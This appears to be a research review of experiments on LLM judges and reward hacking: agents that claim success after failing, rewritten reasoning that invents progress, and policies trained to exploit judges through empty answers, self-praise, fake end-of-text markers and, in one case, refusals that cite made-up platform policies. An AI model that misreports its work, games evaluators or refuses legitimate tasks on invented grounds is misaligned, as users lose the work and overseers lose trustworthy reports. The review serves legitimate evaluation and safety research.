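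An episode in which the agent fixes a real mistake should still not score higher than one with no mistake. Suppose a clean booking scores 1.0 and a needless fee lowers the score by 0.3. Getting the fee refunded restores only 0.25, because it takes extra calls and ties up the customer's money for a week. The repaired episode should then score 0.95, and an episode where the fee is never refunded should score 0.7, however the agent's report describes it. If the judge adds 0.1 for a diligent recovery, the repaired episode scores 1.05, and the agent can score higher by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it than by avoiding it.

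When a score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, an episode without mistakes scores the same as one in which the agent made mistakes and fixed them. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model can also get full credit after abandoning a correct answer and finding it again, and they found that models trained only for accuracy did this more and more often. This does no harm on a practice question, but an agent that has sent an email, deleted a file or paid a non-refundable fee may be unable to undo the action, however well it handles later steps.

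## Experiments that change the report or the steps and watch the judge

The theory does not specify how much a confident report or an early mistake changes a real judge's score. To measure this, researchers collect episodes with known outcomes, change the closing message, the agent's reasoning or a single step, and compare the judge's verdicts. They have to establish the outcomes without relying on the agent's words, usually by checking the contents of a database.

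### How often agents report success after failing

A false success is a failed episode that the agent reported as a success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such episodes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either.

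The agents, built on models from eight families, failed in 1,730 episodes. In 616 of these (36%) the agent claimed success in its closing message, and in 753 (44%) it admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer to a human. The other 361 did not clearly fit either group. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and a manual check of 200 messages confirmed 91.5% of their labels.

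False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, which may make false claims rarer. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom produced 15 false successes and differs from the other two domains in other ways. Among the models, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In such episodes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

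In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music, agents report the outcome by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed episodes with such an entry. This figure covers two agent designs that sometimes report failure. Advani excluded two designs that write "success" whenever they finish, and 3,120 episodes that ended without an entry.

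### Can judges spot a false success?

Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench episodes to five judges, all built on models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a failure score from 0 to 1. The results use AUROC, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the two correctly gives 1.

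| Judge | Full episode | Without closing message | With checklist | Without any agent text | Told to go step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.545 | 0.458 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.513 |

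Several of these results are close to guessing. Simple text classifiers, trained on labelled episodes, reached 0.83.

Removing the closing message raised the AUROC of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 0.576 to 0.640. Sonnet still ranked 36% of pairs incorrectly, which suggests that believing the message was not the only reason it failed. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without the message. With about 100 episodes of each kind, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so Sonnet's gain may be partly chance. When Advani added the benchmark's full specification of the correct result, which the agents never saw, Sonnet reached only 0.632, so ignorance of the task does not explain the errors either.

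The closing message does seem to matter when judges compare two kinds of failure. Across three judges, episodes whose closing messages admitted failure got failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on average, than those with confident ones. If the wording caused this whole gap, c, the bonus for a full claim of success in the weighted-sum model, would be about 0.3. But the wording probably causes only part of it, because agents that admit failure also tend to behave differently, for instance by handing the customer to a human, and the judge can see this in the steps.

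In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, changing only the wording. This flipped the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for both judges and text classifiers. The test was small, but it is the most direct evidence here that the final report itself can change a verdict.

Advani also tested three judges on AppWorld, showing them only the sequence of calls to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.537. The test compared false successes with honest failures. Since both groups had failed, even a judge that recognized every failure would have no reason to rank one above the other and would score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.274 and 0.368, so it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. Advani attributes this to long and complex sequences of calls, which look like progress even if no call changes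 anything.

### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

Agents write out their reasoning throughout an episode, and many judges read it along with the actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested what happens when this reasoning is wrong. The researchers took 800 trajectories of agents working on websites and had a model rewrite the reasoning at every step. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in a verdict came from the reasoning. In one episode, the user wanted a hotel package from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. The agent had written that it needed to select March 30, and the model changed this to say that it had done so and that the system had confirmed the date. A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the original episode because of the wrong date but passed the rewritten one.

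Two of the five rewriting strategies changed only the style, making the agent sound more competent or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that never occurred, or quietly redefining the task. The researchers tested nine judges that can read screenshots and measured how each strategy changed their false-positive rate, the share of failed episodes a judge marks as successful.

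Inventing progress had the largest effect, raising the false-positive rate of judges built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points, or 70 to 100% over their original rates. Sounding competent added 5 to 10 points, and sounding careful had relatively little effect. The more robust judges were affected too. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points, from roughly 16% to 23%, and o4-mini's rate more than doubled, from about 6% to 14%. A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories did not predict how well it resisted the rewriting.

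Warning the judge helped somewhat. When the prompt told it not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the request, the actions and the screenshots, the increase caused by invented progress fell from 7.5 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. For GPT-4o it fell from 27 to 18 points, and for Pixtral 12B only from 36 to 32. Having the judge first list the key requirements of the task also helped, but less consistently. When the judge became more robust, it often recognized fewer of the episodes that really had succeeded.

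In a smaller experiment, agents wrote their own reasoning. Two agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted the same 50 web tasks, one instructed to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but a GPT-4o judge overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points, and a GLM-4.1V judge overestimated it by 19.6 points.

The main experiment rewrote the reasoning throughout each trajectory, so it cannot separate the effect of the ending from that of the rest. A judge that accepts an invented confirmation at step 3 and one that accepts a false final report share the weakness of trusting the agent's account over other evidence. Measuring how much extra weight judges give the ending would require rewriting only an early comment in some trajectories and only the last comment in others.

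### Faults that the reply does not reveal

The judges in those experiments were shown evidence of the failure. A judge that reads only the final report often sees none, and the usual statistics can hide this. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, pay the refund or escalate the case, and reply. A script handles each case correctly. Another program then changes one step and replays the case, producing a faulty trajectory paired with the clean original.

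Mohammadi used six kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each. Four of them leave the reply to the customer exactly as it was:

- paying a refund without checking eligibility
- refunding an amount that the eligibility check did not authorize
- requesting the policy for a product that does not exist
- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy

The other two kinds change the reply. In one, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, and in the other it adds an invented promise.

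A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, received only the request and the reply. That text was the same with or without any of the four hidden faults, so the judge flagged clean originals just as often as faulty trajectories. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty trajectories, depending on the fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, and therefore most of the faulty ones too. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on newer software, the flag rates on hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, again with no difference between faulty and clean trajectories.

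To remove this illusion, Mohammadi uses paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty trajectories flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

If the reward is 1 for a trajectory the judge accepts and 0 for one it flags, then Δ is how much the fault lowers the agent's average reward when nothing else about the episode changes. A judge that flags 76% of faulty trajectories and 76% of clean ones lowers the agent's average reward without rewarding it for avoiding the fault. On average, this equal penalty cancels out of GRPO's advantages.

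Even for faults with visible consequences, a judge can have a high flag rate but much lower paired discrimination. Mohammadi separates faults that lead to a wrong refund or a missing escalation from those that leave the outcome correct. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome, but its paired discrimination on them was only 0.39, all of it from episodes that stopped early and therefore had a different reply. It flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome correct, with a paired discrimination of 0.05.

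Mohammadi then gave the same model different evidence and different instructions:

| What the judge sees | What the judge has to do | Δ on faults that leave the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | about 0 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 |

When the judge saw all the steps and was told to check them, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 clean trajectories. Without that instruction, it still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. The judge needed the steps for all four kinds of fault, and the instruction helped mainly with the less obvious ones.

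This perfect result seems to contradict Advani's finding that judges that went step by step stayed near chance. Differences between the tasks probably explain the contradiction. Mohammadi's judge had the written procedure and a list of possible faults, and each faulty trajectory departed from the procedure at one step. Failures that agents produce by themselves can be harder to identify. When Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk in 60 episodes, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case.

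### The clinical experiments

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same method to agents that work with simulated patient records. They look up laboratory results and place orders for tests, drugs and referrals. Ghafouri started from 193 correct trajectories and made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, read increasing amounts of each trajectory. The results below average over the judges, with instructions to examine each step:

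| What the judge sees | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the answer could not identify even the faults that changed it. If an answer gave a wrong laboratory value, for example, they had no correct value to compare it with. When the judges also saw the record system's responses, they could make that comparison, and false alarms fell sharply.

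The agent's reasoning did not help the judge detect faults that left the answer unchanged, and it lowered paired discrimination by 0.18 on misreported clinical values. The results in *Gaming the Judge* point in the same direction, since fabricated reasoning led judges to overlook what the screenshots showed. In both cases, the judge had to weigh the agent's text against evidence that the agent had not written.

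Better evidence did not make the judges reliable enough to be the only safeguard. If 1% of episodes contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. A majority vote of the judges combined with a rule-based checker detected 97% of the faults, compared with 87% for the vote alone, because the checker caught some errors that most judges missed. The clinical tasks were short, with at most eight rounds of tool use, and each faulty trajectory had a single artificial error.

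### Judges that read the steps and still accept the report

The two fault-injection studies suggest that a judge that has read every step can still have trouble finding false statements in the final report. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught all the hidden faults in the steps, but its paired discrimination on invented promises was only 0.18, about the same as the 0.16 of the judge that saw only the reply.

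The program added one of four invented promises to each reply, and most of that 0.18 came from one of them. The judge caught an apology that offered a voucher in 8 of 8 cases, but it caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42. In one trajectory, the reply ended by saying that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although none of the steps mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the trajectory with a confidence of 0.92. It discussed the reply in most of its 41 misses, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. The experiment used only four invented sentences and one small model, so these results may not generalize.

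Even when they saw the full trajectory, Ghafouri's judges flagged only 49% of misreported values, the lowest rate for any kind of fault. A review of 40 trajectories that judges had passed as safe found nine explanations in which the judge acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record. Part of the problem, then, is that judges can notice an error without considering it serious enough to flag.

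Judges did better on missing actions. Ghafouri deleted a required order from some trajectories while the final answer still reported it as done. Such an answer contains an overclaim, a statement that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. Judges that saw the full trajectory flagged 80% of these cases. A missing order may be easier to notice than a wrong number in a sentence.

A judge that sees the full trajectory can therefore penalize a skipped check, so early steps now have some weight in the score, but a false statement in the ending may still lower the score only slightly. To tell whether the agent has an incentive to overclaim, we need to know how often the judge catches false statements in the report, because it may miss many of them even if it catches most faults overall.

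### Judges with tools can defer to a false hint

A judge with tools can gather its own evidence, for example by querying the database that the agent changed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects judges from misleading claims. The study used four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on coding, database, file and web research tasks. Each judge first evaluated an episode normally, then evaluated it again with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

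The false note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database and found all 200 rows, but then failed the agent in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had other models compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. These models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then changed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence.

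Telling Sonnet to distrust earlier reviews and rely on the evidence cut its rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut the rate at which the note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. Requiring it to cite specific evidence for every criterion lowered the harmful rate only to 16%. Brown and colleagues wrote the first instruction knowing what kind of note to expect, so it might work less well against other misleading claims.

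The result applies only partly to agents' reports. The note was attributed to an expert, and a judge may give less credit to an agent that describes its own work. The same wording had less effect when Brown and colleagues attributed it to an earlier language-model judge. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. On the fifth, SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, notes of success had the larger effect. An agent that overclaims needs the judge to mistake failure for success, so the overall figures may overstate its chances of misleading the judge.

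### Where in a text judges miss errors

If judges noticed late errors more reliably than early ones, their scores would depend more on the end of the episode even without a misleading report. The evidence on this is mixed, and some of it suggests that judges notice errors in the middle most reliably.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on tasks that require several tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. Each judge had to choose between an agent's faulty step and a human annotator's correction of it. Most judges struggled with steps between 60% and 80% of the way through the trajectory. Nath and colleagues suggest that at these steps the agent has to combine earlier results into a new tool call. However, they report how the judges' failures were distributed over positions, which also depends on how many faulty steps each position had. The models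 date from 2024, and current judges may have fewer such problems.

In long documents, models more clearly do worst at finding errors in the middle. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as impossible dates and contradictory figures into 973 financial documents and compared how well models found them at the beginning, middle and end. Qwen3-8B scored 13.0 at the beginning, 9.2 in the middle and 16.8 at the end. Seven of the nine models and settings did best at the end, though one of them had a negligible lead. The exceptions were GPT-3.5, which did best in the middle, and Qwen3-14B when it reasoned before answering, which did best at the beginning. Without reasoning first, Qwen3-14B did best at the end.

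He and colleagues compare the pattern to the human tendency to remember the first and last items of a list, but they did not test this explanation. Financial documents also differ from trajectories, because an error in a report stays in one place while a mistake at step 5 of an episode can leave evidence in many later steps. Neither study moved the same mistake to different positions in one trajectory, a test that would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

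Brown and colleagues varied the position of their misleading note. It had the most effect in the instructions at the start or in a message after the trajectory, and about half as much in the middle. But the note in the middle appeared as a message from the agent, and the one at the end as a message from the user. Judges may have discounted the middle note because it seemed to come from the agent.

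The way step scores are combined can also favour late steps. Nath and colleagues trained a small model to score each step and used it to choose the best of 30 attempts at a task. Scoring each attempt by its highest step score led to a correct choice in 60% of tasks, compared with 26% for the average and 24% for the lowest score. The highest-scoring step in the chosen attempt tended to be a late one. Only the final answer counts in these tasks, so the average and the lowest score needlessly penalize early mistakes from which the agent recovers. Using the highest step score would be a poor reward for the booking agent, because one excellent late step would give the episode a high score whatever fee the customer had paid.

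### From a flaw in the judge to a habit of the agent

All of these experiments measure how a judge responds to existing trajectories. For training to exploit a flaw, the policy also has to produce trajectories with the flawed pattern. The exposure is how often the policy produces that pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

Advani's counts give the first factor, the rate of false success, for agents that had not trained on these judges. About 10% of all airline and retail episodes ended in a false success, compared with 0.4% in telecom. If a judge accepted 70% of these false successes, the exposure would be about 7% in airline and retail and 0.3% in telecom. The same flaw in the judge would therefore enter training more often in airline and retail. If attempts were independent, a GRPO group of eight would contain at least one accepted false success 44% of the time in those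 domains and about 2% of the time in telecom.

The effect of an accepted false success on training depends on the other attempts in the group. If they truly succeed and also score 1, the false claim gains no advantage over them. If the agent cannot yet do the task, the others may honestly report failure and score 0. In a group of four, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the false claim an advantage of +1.73 and each honest report −0.58, so the update makes the false claim more likely and the honest reports less likely.

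The prediction is weaker for faults that leave the judge's evidence unchanged. Zero paired discrimination means that the judge neither penalizes nor rewards skipping an eligibility check. A policy that starts out checking eligibility might keep doing so unless something else, such as a limit on the number of steps, discourages the check.

The risk during training is hardest to estimate for the rewritten reasoning in *Gaming the Judge*. Another model added the false claims of progress afterward, and the agents that sounded confident had been told to sound that way. Fixed trajectories can't show how often a policy would write such reasoning unprompted, or whether training would make it more common, because both depend on what the policy tries and how its score changes as a result.

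## Experiments that train policies against flawed judges

Researchers test whether a policy exploits a judge's errors by training it on the judge's scores and independently checking its answers during training. Most of these experiments use single answers to questions, which are far shorter than an agent's episodes.

### A flaw discovered during training

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding their judge's flaw by accident while training a policy on reasoning questions. The judge, built on Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with a reference solution. In one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept accepting them.

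Other judges had the same weakness to different degrees. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, o1 3% and Claude 4 less than 1%. Zhao and colleagues then trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. These judges rejected almost all the empty answers.

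Zhao and colleagues point out that cues similar to these openings can also appear at the end of an answer, where a model reflects on its work or says it has verified it. They leave those cues to later research.

### Which flaw a policy exploits

A judge can have a flaw that no policy ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from an earlier observation about two judges of mathematics answers. Both accepted nonsense in tests, but in training a policy exploited only the more accurate one. To explain the difference, they predict that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which they count in rewards per training step:

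exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses in which the starting policy writes the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

Researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone "{", random characters, instructions to the grader and bare claims that the answer is correct. The policy, built on the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote such answers unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to reinforce.

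Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by first training the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They divided the patterns into three groups and prepared three starting policies, so that each group appeared at each rate once. A given judge accepts a pattern equally often whichever policy writes it, so this design changes p while f stays the same. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured both factors and recorded the exposure of every pattern.

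The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy
- 9 runs with three further judges on the hard problems
- 3 control runs without planted patterns

Each run lasted 300 steps. In each step, the policy made eight attempts at each of 32 problems, producing 256 responses. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers against the correct ones, but neither the policy nor the training algorithm received its results. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

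In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take over had the highest exposure, which is its false-positive rate multiplied by its frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure. Exploitation started sooner when exposure was higher, and it began after the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took over.

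The two judges from the earlier observation behaved as the formula predicts. The more accurate judge agreed with the correct labels 97.9% of the time, against 93.3% for the other. But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the less accurate judge did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one run.

Further runs tested the formula with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. In one pair, both patterns were unsupported claims of success. One was that "my advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. The other was that theorems could prove the answer correct, which the judge accepted 90% of the time. The policy wrote the algorithms claim several times as often as the theorems claim and exploited it first. Exposure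 correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six of these two-pattern runs.

The frequency of each pattern predicts only which one spreads first. In three of the four runs where the less convincing pattern initially won because it was more frequent, the more convincing one later replaced it. Once most episodes in a group use the first pattern, it no longer scores above the group's average, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

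The evidence is limited because all 12 successful predictions come from three starting policies, and because planting patterns does not show how they would arise naturally. Newer judges may also have fewer such flaws. Qwen3.8 27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and rejected almost everything else, but Qwen3.6 35B, also from 2026, still accepted a lone "{" on 85%.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

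All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns on those problems had exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason lies in GRPO's advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

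√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor 7/8 appears because this version of GRPO divides by the sample standard deviation. If the judge accepts only an empty answer out of the eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five others, the advantage falls to 0.54. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted empty answer's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

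A pattern also loses something whenever the judge rejects it. Ignoring the factor 7/8, an accepted answer gains (1 − q)/s and a rejected one loses q/s, where s = √(q(1 − q)). A pattern that the judge accepts with probability f therefore has an average advantage of

f(1 − q)/s − (1 − f)q/s = (f − q)/s

A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won before and predicted that the pattern with the next-highest exposure would take over. It never did. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers overall. Multiplying the average advantage by p gives a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.974.

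The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. If difficulty explains most of it, agents are at greatest risk when they train on tasks they usually fail.

### Applying the formula to endings

No one has tested this formula on the endings of agent episodes, but an example with invented numbers can show which habit the agent would learn first. Suppose that in 20% of its episodes, an agent fails the task but ends with an unsupported claim of success, and the judge accepts 30% of these claims. In 0.2% of episodes, the agent also uses a trick, such as a fake system message declaring the task complete, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

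| | Confident closing | Rare trick |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent writes it | 20% | 0.2% |
| How often the judge accepts it | 30% | 90% |
| Rewards per step of 256 episodes | 15.4 | 0.5 |
| p(f − q)/s if the judge accepts 20% of all episodes | +0.050 | +0.0035 |
| p(f − q)/s if the judge accepts 35% of all episodes | −0.021 | +0.0023 |

The closing earns over 30 times as many rewards as the trick, although a test of the judge alone would rank the trick as the worse flaw. The closing would reach the range of 234 to 804 rewards within about 15 to 50 steps, whereas the trick, at its starting rate, would earn only about 140 in 300 steps.

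Once the judge accepts 35% of all episodes, as in the last row, the confident closing would die out only if it competed with solving the task. An empty mathematics answer does compete, because it replaces the attempt. An agent writes its closing message after the work has already failed, so the alternative is an honest report of failure. If the judge never accepts such a report, the report's average advantage is −0.35/0.48, or −0.73, compared with −0.10 for the false claim. Training discourages both, but it discourages the honest report much more, so in failed episodes the agent shifts towards false claims.

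Agents also produce the pattern without anyone planting it. At the hypothetical exposure of 7% calculated earlier from Advani's airline and retail episodes, false successes would earn about 18 rewards in each step of 256 episodes. These figures are an inference from a study of short mathematics answers, and a larger agent could pick up a habit at a quite different rate.

### Training on a known liking for self-praise

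Self-praise after an answer is closer to a final report than a lone bracket is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge this weakness deliberately, in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores an answer's quality, a second detects a chosen feature, and the reward is

R = quality score + α × b

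where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5. In the weighted-sum model of the judge's score, α plays the part of c, the bonus for claiming success. Because Wang and colleagues record the quality score separately, they can see when the reward rises without it.

They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, and tried four biases on each. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bias:

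| Task | The judge's bias | What the policy learned to write | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | Remarks after the answer, saying that it meets the request | 478 |
| Instructions | Certain words | More and more words related to "empower" | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | A rigid three-part structure | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | A closing comment that the answer meets the user's needs | 460 |
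| Health | Certain words | A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" | 91 |
| Health | Tone | Polite or reassuring closing lines | 68 |

In four of the six cases, the policy put the rewarded text at the end. The biases for closing phrases and friendly tone may have required that placement, but Wang and colleagues describe the self-praise bias only as a preference for explicit self-commendation.

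The policies trained with the self-praise bonus got worse at their tasks. On an instruction-following benchmark, the original model scored 31.7. Training without a bias raised this to 33.3, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Quality fell even though the reward still included the quality score. This resembles the effort model, in which a large weight on the ending draws effort from everything else. But the praise itself may also have lowered the scores, for example by breaking an instruction about length or format.

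Self-praise took much longer to appear than a friendly tone. To explain this, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps of each run and divided the odds that a good answer contained the feature by the odds for the other answers. The ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, so good answers contained it less often, and 1.02 for the tone bias. A feature that appears in good answers is reinforced by the positive advantages those answers receive, in the same way that a polished ending reinforced the misread fare rule in the four-attempt example. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, and a feature's initial rarity probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why two combinations produced no exploitation.

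If the explanation is right, an agent could learn to overclaim faster than these policies learned to praise themselves, because agents naturally write "the booking is confirmed" after real successes. The claim therefore accompanies good work from the start.

CHERRL cannot show how strongly ordinary judges favour self-praise, because the researchers set the size of the bonus themselves. Text that appeals to a judge also does not always appear at the end of a response. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that improves prompts by trial and error exploited a judge's preference for certain technical keywords by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The program repeatedly selected prompts by the judge's score, without reinforcement learning.

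### What policies wrote to win over reasoning judges

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, which rated answers to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the reference judge rate the policies' answers.

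Policies trained on the judges without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but lower and lower scores from the reference judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline. For policies trained on the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of the best-scoring policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, assessed the response as a correct refusal with a clear reason, and invented the text of a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

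The trick worked on other judges too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, this policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. A second policy, which Liu and colleagues trained on a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the same part and 86.2% on a set of difficult requests. This second policy inserted false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praised its own answer, and added requirements that the answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's.

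The self-assessment is especially relevant to final reports because the policy wrote it after its answer, as though someone else had evaluated the work. Liu and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so it is unclear how much the assessment contributed beyond the refusal and the invented policy. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

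Standard accuracy tests did not predict which judges would better resist exploitation during training. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed more closely with the reference judge (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement) than a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did (85.9). Giving the larger judge a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policy still exploited it. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is also only as reliable as the reference judge, which rated the refusals highly. If a training judge and the reference judge share a flaw, a high score from the reference judge does not confirm that the policy has improved.

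### The dispute over learning to mislead evaluators

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), made a similar argument about human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy on scores from a reward model that imitates human preferences. The paper reported that this training made language models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, which were answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. It described this as an unintended result of ordinary training.

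Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the setup produced much of this effect. They found in the original paper's code that the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy saw only a short excerpt, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions and supported it with invented quotations.

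They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer well, but does not fully explain the original decline.

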